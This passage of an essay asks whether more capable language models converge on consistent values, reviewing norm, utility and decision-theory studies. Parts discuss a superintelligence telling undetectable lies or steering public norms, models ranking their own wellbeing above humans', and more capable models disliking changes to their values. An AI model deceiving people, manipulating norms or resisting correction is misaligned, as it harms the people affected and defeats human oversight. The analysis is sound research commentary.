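Railton compares moral learning with language learning. Neural networks pick up grammar by learning to predict large amounts of text, without anyone programming in the rules. A good enough system could translate Villon's line about the snows of yesteryear and keep its tone without feeling nostalgia. Railton suggests that general-purpose learning might pick up the ethical structure of human dealings in much the same way. Brain scans offer some support, since ethical judgement mostly engages areas that people also use for memory, for imagining the future and for working out what others think. He also points out that companies and governments make commitments, keep contracts and hold themselves to rules, though they have no feelings.

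This is a good account of how a machine could acquire moral knowledge, but one of Railton's conditions concerns motivation. He says an artificial system could do what empathy does if it could model other people's inner states and "accord intrinsic weight to others' imputed goals" when choosing what to do. However, modelling other people improves only a system's forecasts, and it can become very good at that without giving their goals any intrinsic weight.

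Railton expects skill and concern to develop together because much of human intelligence depends on cooperation. An infant who trusted nobody until she had proof of their honesty would never learn whom to trust. A fleet of self-driving cars will learn to drive safely much faster if the cars share what they have learned than if each withholds its data to gain an advantage. He cites psychopaths' deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing harm to themselves, which make it hard for them to stick to long-term plans. He concedes that manipulative people can be clever and successful, but says they succeed only by exploiting a community that others keep going. He knows of no human community in which most people behave in trust games as purely selfish calculators would.

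But cooperating for the benefits it brings is an instrumental goal. A car that shares data to get data in return has a reason to stop once it can learn more on its own. Infants, on Railton's own account, are already curious, trusting and inclined to help before they learn from experience whom to trust and help. Engineers would have to find some counterpart to that starting point, perhaps something like approval reward, or else train agents for so long in settings where cooperation is beneficial that they come to value it for its own sake. Railton has given a reason to expect some concern for others in machines that develop among partners they need, but less reason to expect it in machines that can do without partners.

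### Norms without shared values

People can cooperate without wanting the same things. A devout Catholic and an atheist can share an office for twenty years if they both keep it tidy and neither tries to convert the other. *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Leibo et al., 2024) bases its account of good behaviour in AI systems on this kind of arrangement. What counts as appropriate depends on the setting. People behave one way with friends and another at work, and a comedy-writing assistant should not behave like a customer-service agent. Communities maintain these standards by approving and disapproving of what people do. On this theory, people mostly don't calculate consequences when they follow a norm. They in effect ask what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and complete the familiar pattern much as a language model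 continues a text.

If this is right, developers need systems that can learn and follow the norms of each setting, rather than a single set of values that everyone accepts. That is a more modest aim, and perhaps a natural one for a machine trained to predict what people write. However, communities have enforced cruel norms as firmly as decent ones, and a system that simply fits in will follow both kinds. Somebody still has to decide which norms a machine should follow when communities disagree.

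Language models can also form conventions among themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put models into groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents met at random and each chose a name from a list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own recent meetings, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. Even so, whole groups settled on one name. Some names won more often than chance would predict, even when a single agent with no history had no preference among them, so a developer who tested the agents one at a time could not have foreseen the group's choice.

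The experimenters then added agents that always used a different name, whatever the others did. With enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched to their name. The number needed varied with the model and the name the group had already adopted, but a minority could be enough.

A simplified model shows how a committed minority can change the name a whole group uses. Suppose everyone in a large group says A, except for some committed agents who always say B, and each ordinary agent uses the name it heard most often in its last five meetings. If a tenth of the group is committed to B, fewer than one in a hundred ordinary agents will by chance have heard B in most of those meetings, and the group keeps using A. If a quarter is committed, about one in ten will have. Those agents then say B too, which makes B more common in everyone else's meetings, and soon nearly the whole group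 has switched.

A convention of this kind is not a value in the sense of a final goal. The ordinary agents were trying to score points before and after the switch, and only their prediction of what a partner would say had changed. Similarly, drivers who move from Britain to France start driving on the right without changing their values. The convention is also not a shared norm, because nobody enforced it. An agent that chose the wrong name lost points for itself and its partner, but the partner could not punish it and had no reason to think it had behaved badly.

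The naming convention would be more like a value if agents kept using the old name after it began to lose them points, or gave up points to penalise agents who had abandoned it. The committed agents did keep their name even when they lost points by it, but only because the experimenters made them. Human conventions sometimes do turn into values. People may start wearing black to funerals because everyone else does, and come to feel that bright colours would insult the dead. The naming game was much too short and simple to show whether something similar can happen in a group of language models.

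### When one agent is far stronger

Norms work partly because people can catch and punish each other. Suppose a trader would gain £100 by breaking a promise, but would lose £1,000 in business if the other traders found out. If he cares only about money, he will keep the promise as long as the chance of discovery is above 10%. A machine much cleverer than the people around it might reduce that chance to almost zero, and it might be too powerful for them to punish even if they caught it. Norms that work among people of similar strength might then fail to constrain the machine.

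In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether this is a real problem, and he presents his thinking as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist argues that a superintelligence with the human desire for prestige could brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains so that they could admire it more. It might not stay honest either. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence might think of lies that nobody could detect, so it would never picture being caught. On this view, approval reward can produce cooperation among people who can shame each other, but it cannot protect the weak from the very strong.

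The optimist replies that people also care about being a certain kind of person. Some try to live as Jesus would wish, or as a favourite cartoon character would. They can't brainwash the character into approving of them, because it doesn't exist. Examining his own honesty, Byrnes finds that he dreads being caught in a lie even if the other person wouldn't much mind. But he happily disagrees with people in public when he is sure he is right, though he knows they will think less of him. Pride in being honest and correct explains this pattern better than fear of disapproval does, and pride can motivate people even when nobody is watching.

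The pessimist doubts that such pride would last without occasional reminders from real people, since people who are isolated or have unchecked power often start behaving badly. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and Lee still had to reckon with colleagues, voters and neighbouring countries. Parents are a better example, because they have almost total power over a newborn baby, who can't punish or shame them, and most of them treat it tenderly. But they do so out of love, so the example shows that kindness can survive an enormous difference in power and gives no reason to think that respect for norms would.

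Byrnes currently thinks a machine could have motives that hold up under extreme differences in power, but only if its designers set it up correctly. Much depends on how it comes to be proud of its honesty. It might learn to be proud of whatever pleases the people it admires, as a man might take up wine because his friends think it is sophisticated. The danger is that people reward a machine for seeming honest, which is probably easier to learn than being honest, because people react immediately to how a speaker comes across.

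Pride can also grow out of something the agent already enjoys, as when a man who loves the taste of wine comes to admire other wine lovers and see himself as one of them. Byrnes hopes that a machine with a built-in dislike of confusion could similarly become proud of finding out the truth and telling it to others. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous himself. He admits that the plan is convoluted and he doesn't fully understand the mechanism, and his main evidence for it is his own character.

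A very powerful agent may also be able to change norms instead of breaking them. Byrnes imagines a machine that respects society's norms but also wants the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible. It might gradually shift public opinion, perhaps without intending to, until filling the universe with blissful matter seemed acceptable. The optimist answers that a machine that really respected people's norms would notice that it was changing them and object. Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible but not inevitable, and that avoiding it depends on finding the right balance between the machine's motives, though nobody knows what that balance is.

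The naming experiment gives some reason to worry that an AI system could change people's moral norms, because the committed agents overturned a convention without breaking any rule of the game. Copies of a single AI system that talk to millions of people could form a similar committed minority. People's moral norms are harder to change than the models' arbitrary name was, so such a system would need more time or more influence, but it might have plenty of both.

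## Whether larger language models hold more consistent and more similar values

If someone prefers saving a forest to winning a car, but changes his mind when the car is mentioned first, it is hard to say that he values one over the other. Language models can likewise discuss ethics fluently without having a settled standard for ranking outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' choices fit such a standard. It reported that the choices of more capable models fit better, and that these models also had more preferences in common. If these findings are right, greater competence tends to come with particular values, which would support the tendency claim.

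### Turning choices into scores

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to see whether it affected the answers. They tested 23 chat models, 18 of them open models that anyone can download.

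Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so a program picked the pairs whose ranking was still most uncertain. The researchers then fitted a utility function to the answers. They assumed that an outcome's score varies a little from one question to the next around a fixed average, which gives

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is the variance, or how much the score varies, and Φ converts the fraction into a probability. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average score of 2 and the kayak 1, and each score has a variance of 0.5. The fraction equals 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the fall in poverty 84% of the time. The researchers find the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices, then check them against choices they had set aside.

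No such scores exist if preferences are circular. Suppose a model prefers a horse to a kayak, the kayak to some cloud storage, and the cloud storage to the horse. The first two preferences require the horse to score higher than the storage, but the third requires the opposite. Like Parfit's man with his operation, an agent with these preferences would pay for a series of swaps and end up where it started.

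Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, became much rarer as models became more capable, and fell below 1% of sets of three outcomes in the largest. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. Larger models also chose more firmly and were less affected by the order of the options, and the fitted scores predicted more of their choices.

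The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Larger models usually score higher, but so do models trained longer or on better data. The trend therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other factors that raise scores.

### Whether the scores guide anything else

A model could answer a quiz consistently without applying the same standard elsewhere, so the researchers also asked about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the score of a gamble came closer to the average score of its possible results, weighted by their chances, as expected utility theory requires. This also held when the model had to estimate the chances itself. For instance, its score for a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was close to the average of its scores for the individual candidates,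 weighted by its estimates of their chances.

More capable models also seemed to value some situations as means to an end, rating them higher when they were more likely to lead to something good. The effect disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

In a further test, the models answered open questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time. That is far more often than chance would produce with many paintings to choose from, but a substantial minority of answers still didn't match the scores. All of these tests also rely on what a model says it would prefer, and none observed what it does when its choice has real effects.

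### What the models preferred

Some of the preferences were disturbing. To compare how a model values different people's lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about various numbers of lives from each country and fitted a curve to the scores:

U(*N*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

They then worked out how many lives from one country had the same score as one life from another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, one Japanese life scored about the same as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about the same as ten Christian lives. GPT-4o's own wellbeing scored above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems scored above that of some humans. If asked directly whether it prefers one country's people to another's, GPT-4o might answer no.

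These exchange rates are sensitive to how much a model's scores change with the number of lives. Suppose *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten American lives have the same score as one Japanese life. If *a* were 2.3 instead, the same difference in *b* would make one Japanese life worth fewer than three American ones. An extreme exchange rate can therefore arise partly because a model's scores change little with the number of people involved.

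Other results were less alarming. More capable models were more averse to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. Most models had similar, left-leaning views on American policy.

More capable models also appeared less willing to have their values changed. To test this, the researchers added outcomes in which the model would later have the opposite preference. For example, a model that preferred a fall in poverty to a kayak might rate a future in which it preferred the kayak. The researchers checked whether the model disliked such reversals more when its original preference was stronger. This tendency was stronger in more capable models.

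A paperclip maximiser would also usually prefer to keep its goal. However, the measure is weaker evidence of unwillingness to change than it sounds. A model that answered these odd questions at random would show no link between the size of a change and its preference, so part of the trend may only mean that more capable models answer the questions more sensibly. A model that rated every change as good, but small changes as better than large ones, would also count as unwilling. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show that current models actively resist attempts to change their values.

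### Consistent, similar and good

Preferences can be consistent without being good. GPT-4o's ratings of lives were regular enough to fit a curve, but most people would call them bigoted. If every other model rated lives the same way, the models' values would be similar but no better. A kind person torn between honesty and tact may choose inconsistently and still have better values than those models.

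The same paper shows how easily training can change what a model prefers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to agree with a simulated panel of American citizens, whose profiles they drew from census data. They used about 10,000 questions, and added a term to the training to preserve the model's other abilities. On new questions, its agreement with the panel's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Nothing about the model's level of intelligence had tied it to its earlier preferences. (Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's values far beyond that task.)

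### Consistency under harder tests

A utility function can fit a fixed list of outcomes and still fail when the outcomes change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the 2025 experiments and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best. A ladder about a recession might run from a deep depression to a brief dip. They kept 100 ladders after checks, compared every version with 30 other statements, and asked each question 20 times. If a model chooses a severe recession over some other outcome 40% of the time, it should choose a milder recession over that same outcome at least 40% of the time.

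They tested 16 configurations of recent models, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-rung curves never dipped. Yet when a model compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one about 97% of the time. So a model may have a preference cycle, choosing a mild recession over a severe one, the severe one over some third outcome, and that third outcome over the mild one.

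This result conflicts with the earlier figure of less than 1% less than it seems to. Three outcomes drawn at random from the original list are often very different, such as a kayak, an asteroid and a carbon tax, so a model can rank them easily. Neighbouring rungs are much closer together. Each curve also has six steps and fails if it dips at any of them. If each step had an 8% chance of dipping, independently of the others, about 61% of curves would pass. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction, with a statistically reliable upward trend in 77% of cases.

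The results are stronger evidence against the claim that consistency grows with size. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 comes in three sizes. With reasoning off, the smallest passed on 25.3% of curves, the middle one on 54.1% and the largest on 41.3%. With reasoning on, the figures were 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed on 60.0%. But developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this may make the small ones more consistent. Comparing sizes within one model family therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size.

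Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model, but its effect on other models varied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 76.0% to 80.1%, the highest score of any model, while the Chinese model GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Opus may have had an advantage because it wrote the ladders. It may also have benefited from the scoring, since a completely flat curve passes, as when a model rejects all seven versions of an outcome every time. Opus's average curves were unusually flat, so some of its passes may reflect choices that the ladder never affected.

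*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a different weakness in models' moral choices. The researchers gave five models pairs of short scenes and asked which was morally worse. In one scene, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, the American ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are. Every scene shows someone violating one of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and not causing physical harm. The models, tested without reasoning, were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders, for a total of 60 sets of choices across the five models.

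In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of the principles, if a probability of at least one half counts as a preference. The model favoured one side of every pair with at least 90% probability in only 8 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking. Random choices would almost never fit a ranking, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choices among seven principles contain no cycle. But each set contains 35 triples of principles, and a single circular triple is enough to fail the set. If the 24 failing sets had between one and five circular triples each, only about 1% to 6% of all triples across the 60 sets would be circular. Cycles alone are therefore weak evidence that these models have no moral priorities.

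The effect of order is harder to explain away. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the two scenes in each pair, 26 of 30 comparisons produced a different ranking or a different failure. At one level of severity, Grok treated causing physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as nearly the least bad in the other. Averaging over orders and levels of severity hid this instability and gave four of the five models tidy, nearly identical rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of them, the average ranking matched none of the rankings the model had produced before averaging.

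An invented example shows how averaging can create a ranking. The numbers are the probabilities that a model judges the first principle named to be the more serious:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | cycle |
| Reversed order | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | cycle |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A, then B, then C |

The 2025 experiments also averaged over both orders of the options. Mazeika and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model with no preference between two outcomes may always pick "A". Averaging turns those answers into a 50–50 split, which correctly represents indifference. It also made the fitted scores better at predicting choices. They found that such order effects were rarer in larger models. But averaging can also produce a ranking that the model never uses. Someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice presents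 the options in only one order, so the average is a poor guide to the answer they will get.

Rewording the instructions can matter as much as order. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, asked 12 models to rank 140 moral statements from most to least important, and repeated the task ten times at each of two levels of randomness. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave the same ranking every time. The correlation between GPT-5.1's rankings was about 0.48, where 1 means identical. When the researchers rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its average rankings before and after was 0.10 at the lower level of randomness and 0.30 at the higher one.

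In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, GPT-4o's scores hardly changed when the researchers rephrased the question, translated it into other languages or put it in the middle of a programming task. The results may differ because ordering 140 statements at once is much harder than choosing between two. The rewording test also used only three runs per version. Still, it shows that preferences that are stable in one format need not carry over to another.

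### Why models might come to agree

Mazeika and colleagues compared different models' scores for the same outcomes and found that the scores of more capable models were more alike, even across companies. They suggest that this is because the models learn from much of the same text, which is a simpler explanation than the convergence that moral realists hope for, in which intelligent minds discover the same truths. They did not test this explanation.

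Training on the same text can explain why models' values become more similar as the models become more capable. Suppose each model's scores consist of a pattern shared by all the models, learned from that text, plus its own random errors. If the errors vary as much as the pattern does, two models' scores will have a correlation of 0.5. If better training reduces the variance of the errors to a quarter of the pattern's, the correlation rises to 0.8. The models agree more because each has learned the same pattern more accurately, whether that pattern is a prejudice or a moral truth. This fits the argument that language models learn values along with knowledge, but it means those values depend on what people happened to write.

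After pretraining, companies also train their models to behave in similar ways, and some train new models on the answers of existing ones. Every model in the 2025 experiments was a chat model that had been through this later training, so the experiments can't show how much of the agreement came from it and how much came from the pretraining text.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked 106 models about 150,000 questions each, based on the World Values Survey. They compared the models' answers with each other and with those of about 95,000 people around the world. They scored both models and people on the same ten dimensions from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, including power, security, tradition and benevolence. The most advanced models mostly clustered together at the edge of the human range or beyond it.

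The average distance between people on this map was 0.527. Nine of the 12 models that the researchers classed as leading closed-source systems were at least 0.92 from the average person, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 away. Nine of the 12 were also closest to a type of person who scores high on excitement, power and independence, a type that makes up only about a tenth of the survey's respondents. This supports the 2025 finding that advanced models have similar values, but shows that they aren't simply converging on what most people value.

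Doubao 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and Claude Opus 4.6 were exceptions to the cluster, at only 0.536 and 0.608 from the average person. Half of the 12 closed-source models came from OpenAI, which may explain some of their similarity. By Zhang and colleagues' own figures, each closed-source model's answers varied more, on average, than those of the smaller open models, although they describe the closed-source models as having especially concentrated values.

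How far a model's values are from the average person's is also a poor measure of how good they are. A model that cared more than most people do about those in other countries would be far from the average, and so would a model that cared about nobody.

Zheng and colleagues compared models with 35 people from 22 countries who had sorted the same 140 moral statements. The people fell into three groups, whose main concerns were protecting others, public decency, and liberty with accountability. The researchers measured how closely the structure of each model's rankings matched that of the human rankings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best scores were 0.372 on one measure and 0.176 on another. Newer models weren't reliably closer to people. For example, on the first measure, with randomness set to its lowest, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.277 and the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.186.

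The method partly explains the low numbers. The human structure came from differences between people, while each model's structure came from differences between repeated runs of that model. There is no particular reason to expect random variation in one model's answers to resemble disagreement among 35 people. A more direct comparison, between a model's average ranking and the most similar human viewpoint, also found little agreement, with a highest correlation of 0.332. This comparison gives no sign that more capable models are approaching human moral priorities, and the researchers did not test whether the models agree with each other.

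The best evidence that training accounts for models' values comes from comparing models before and after they are trained to be assistants. Zhang and colleagues found that this training made a model's answers more concentrated and shifted its values. Qwen models moved almost directly towards the human average, while early Llama models moved in a considerably different direction. That the training recipe made so much difference suggests that greater intelligence alone does not determine a model's values.

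## Skill at decision theory and preference for one decision theory

Mazeika and colleagues measured models' competence with a general exam and their values with questions about kayaks and asteroids. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, allows a closer comparison because researchers can test a model's skill and its opinions on the same problems. They can ask what a particular theory recommends, which has a correct answer that even people who reject the theory accept. They can also ask what the model itself would do, and experts disagree about the right answer to that. A model can be good at the first kind of question without favoring the theory, just as a historian can explain the Catholic doctrine of baptism without believing it.

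If skill determined how a model answers the disputed questions, the most skilled models should give the same answers. It should also be hard to train a model to give different answers without making it worse at decision theory.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known dispute concerns a problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take box B alone or take both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed which the agent will choose. He put the million in box B if he expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

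Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good result. Taking only box B is strong evidence that the million is there:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The theory therefore recommends taking one box. It would do so even if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

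Causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best result. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, and the agent can't change that now. If *q* is the probability that the million is there, taking only box B is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

Evidential and causal decision theory both recommend the act with the highest expected utility, but P(*o* | *a*) means something different in each. In evidential decision theory it is the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent has chosen *a*, while in causal decision theory it is the probability that *a* would bring the outcome about. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see into box B would always want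 the agent to take both. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, the largest group, about 39%, chose both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory, in 2017. It treats a choice as the output of a procedure that a good predictor must, in effect, also have run. The agent should choose the output that would have the best results everywhere the procedure runs. In Newcomb's problem, an agent following this theory also takes one box.

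### More skilled models lean one way

In December 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some test skill at decision theory, and others ask about points that decision theorists dispute. They found that models that scored higher on the skill questions tended to give answers more in line with evidential decision theory on the disputed ones. So did models that scored higher on general measures of capability, such as MMLU and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better.

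The question set, now called DTBench, has 407 skill questions and 130 attitude questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Random guessing scores 40% on the skill questions, and a perfect reasoner should score close to 100% because a second expert checked every answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 98%. The best models can therefore identify what each theory recommends, so misunderstanding the theories can't explain much of their preference for one theory.

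The correlation between skill and rejecting the causal answers also appears in newer models, but its strength varies by developer. It is about 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's models, and only about 0.55 among OpenAI's. Release date predicts the attitudes of Anthropic's flagship models just as well as skill does, so something else that Anthropic changed steadily over the same period could have caused those attitudes.

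Guessing could also produce a correlation between skill and preference. Suppose every model gives the evidential answer to 90% of the questions it understands and picks at random between two answers on the rest. A model that understands 40% of the questions will give 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66% evidential answers, and one that understands them all will give 90%. The second model would seem to favour evidential decision theory more, although both favour it equally on the questions they understand.

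Oesterheld and colleagues tested this explanation by grouping questions about the same scenario and checking whether a model's overall skill still predicted its attitude after accounting for its skill on that scenario. It did, so guessing is probably not the whole explanation, though having only a few questions per scenario gives a rough measure of how well a model understands it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a test that varied how much computation each of several models spent on thinking before it answered. With more thinking, the models did better on the skill questions and also agreed more with evidential decision theory. Differences in training can't explain a difference between two runs of the same model, so this is better evidence that reasoning itself changes the answers. But more thinking may move a model towards an opinion it had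 already picked up in training, by giving it time to recall more of the arguments for that opinion.

*Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, reports 5,760 answers from models, of which on average 84% supported evidential decision theory. The same models answered 93.8% of questions about that theory correctly but only 48.7% of questions about causal decision theory. They may therefore favour evidential decision theory partly because they understand it better, rather than from considered judgement. This explanation fails for a model that scores 98% on DTBench, but it may account for some of the preference in weaker models.

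The most skilled models may not favour evidential decision theory itself. DTBench scores answers only as evidential or causal, and functional decision theory gives the evidential answer to most of the benchmark's questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that the recommendation matched the evidential answer, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the recommendation matched the causal answer, and it gave that answer 10 times.

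In one of the 12, a perfect predictor sent the agent a letter asking for money. Paying would show that a scandal the agent feared had not happened, so evidential decision theory favoured paying. But paying could not undo a scandal, and Mythos 5 refused to pay.

Only those 12 transcripts can distinguish between the two theories, and no expert checked whether the model had worked out the functional answer correctly. Anthropic also notes that the model may have answered as it did partly because it recognised that it was being tested. But *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) found the same preference with a more direct question. When asked which decision theory is correct, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

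### One box, even for an extra dollar

Simpler surveys suggest that nearly all recent models one-box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported in June 2025 that every model its author tried took one box. The author, who favours functional decision theory, was tempted to conclude that AI systems converge on one-boxing because it is the smart choice, although none of the models cited that theory and some explicitly preferred evidential decision theory. The reasons a model gives also may not be what caused its answer. The author wondered, too, whether different wording would change the results.

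In early 2026, someone informally tested seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on Newcomb's problem. All seven took one box. The tester then asked whether they would choose differently if box B could contain only $1,001 instead of $1 million. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes, Gemini became much less confident, Qwen3-Max declined to answer, and the other three still took one box.

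It may seem that the models which kept their answer were the more principled. But with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation now favours both boxes:

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

One box is the better choice only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. A model that assumed a perfect predictor could correctly stay with one box and gain a dollar. That assumption doesn't explain Grok 4's choice. Like DeepSeek, it calculated roughly $990 for one box and $1,010 for both, but it still took one box. It may have been repeating a familiar answer to a famous problem instead of applying any of the three theories.

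The check was a single conversation with each model, so it can't show how often any of them would switch. In another informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes, but took only one when instructed to ignore what most philosophers think. Deference to experts can evidently affect a model's answer as much as its own reasoning does.

The text that models learn from could explain both the skill and the preference. In a 2013 survey of more than a thousand users of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss these problems, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. If much of the detailed writing about predictors and copies comes from one-boxers, a model trained on it will learn their opinions along with their methods. Nobody has tested this by training one model with such writing and another without it.

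### Training a model to change its mind

The Kimi experiment tested whether training could move a model's preference in the other direction. The researchers took Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, and had it play a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each copy chose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and the points were as follows:

| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
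|---|---|---|
| This copy cooperates | 1 point | −1 point |
| This copy defects | 2 points | 0 points |

A player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, since that earns one point more whatever the other player does. Evidential decision theory can recommend cooperating, because the other player is a copy with the same settings and instructions and will probably make the same choice. It recommends cooperating if the two choices match more than 75% of the time.

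The researchers wrote 32 versions of the game. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to keep the usual price or slash it. In each round of training, Kimi answered every version 16 times. An answer's score was the average number of points its choice would win against the other 15 answers. Training then made answers that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

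This method favours defection. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperating answer faces 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, so it scores (11 − 4) / 15, or about 0.47. A defecting answer faces 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors, so it scores 24 / 15 = 1.6. The average score is 0.75, so training strengthens defection. As more answers defect, the average falls, from 1 if all 16 cooperate to 0 if all 16 defect.

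After 70 rounds, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, which are abstract and were not part of the game, 24 answers moved from purely evidential to purely causal and 2 moved the other way. The net shift was about 32% of the questions that Kimi had previously given purely evidential answers to.

In the comments below the post, the researchers said that Kimi's score on the skill questions fell so little that they could hardly distinguish the drop from chance. Kimi could therefore work out what each theory recommends about as well as before, but it endorsed causal decision theory more often. Skill at decision theory does not determine which theory a model prefers, and the correlation between skill and preference in released models must depend partly on how developers train them.

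The depth of the change is less clear. Before training, Kimi never said that cooperating with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma was irrational, and afterwards it said so 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its written reasoning tended to end up agreeing with the forum that cooperating is rational. One reader suggested that Kimi had simply learned to defect, and that human writing associates defecting with causal decision theory. If so, the training may have changed the arguments Kimi readily gave more than any settled conviction it had.

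Some readers thought that a training method that lowers the average score must be broken. Others replied that standard reinforcement learning works this way, because it improves each choice while treating the other copies as fixed. The same would happen in Newcomb's problem if the prediction depended only on the model's general tendency. All the answers in a group would face the same prediction, so those that took both boxes would always score $1,000 more, and training would make one-boxing steadily rarer.

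This makes the trend in released models somewhat surprising, since AI companies use a great deal of reinforcement learning. One of DTBench's developers takes the trend as evidence that companies don't yet do much training that would push models towards causal decision theory. Companies can also score a pair of copies by their joint total, which is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. That strengthens cooperation, and it might make models more sympathetic to evidential or functional decision theory by the same mechanism as in the Kimi experiment. The researchers say they have shown only that the effect is possible in a very simple setting, and they can't estimate its size in commercial training.

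### Whether a decision theory is a value

A decision theory is a method for getting from the facts and a standard for scoring outcomes to a choice, so it is not a value in the sense of such a standard. The one-boxer and the two-boxer both want as much money as possible, and they can agree on every fact about the boxes and the predictor, but they use different methods to choose. A decision theory does resemble a value in that an agent can understand both theories perfectly and still prefer one. Experts who have studied the same arguments for decades still disagree.

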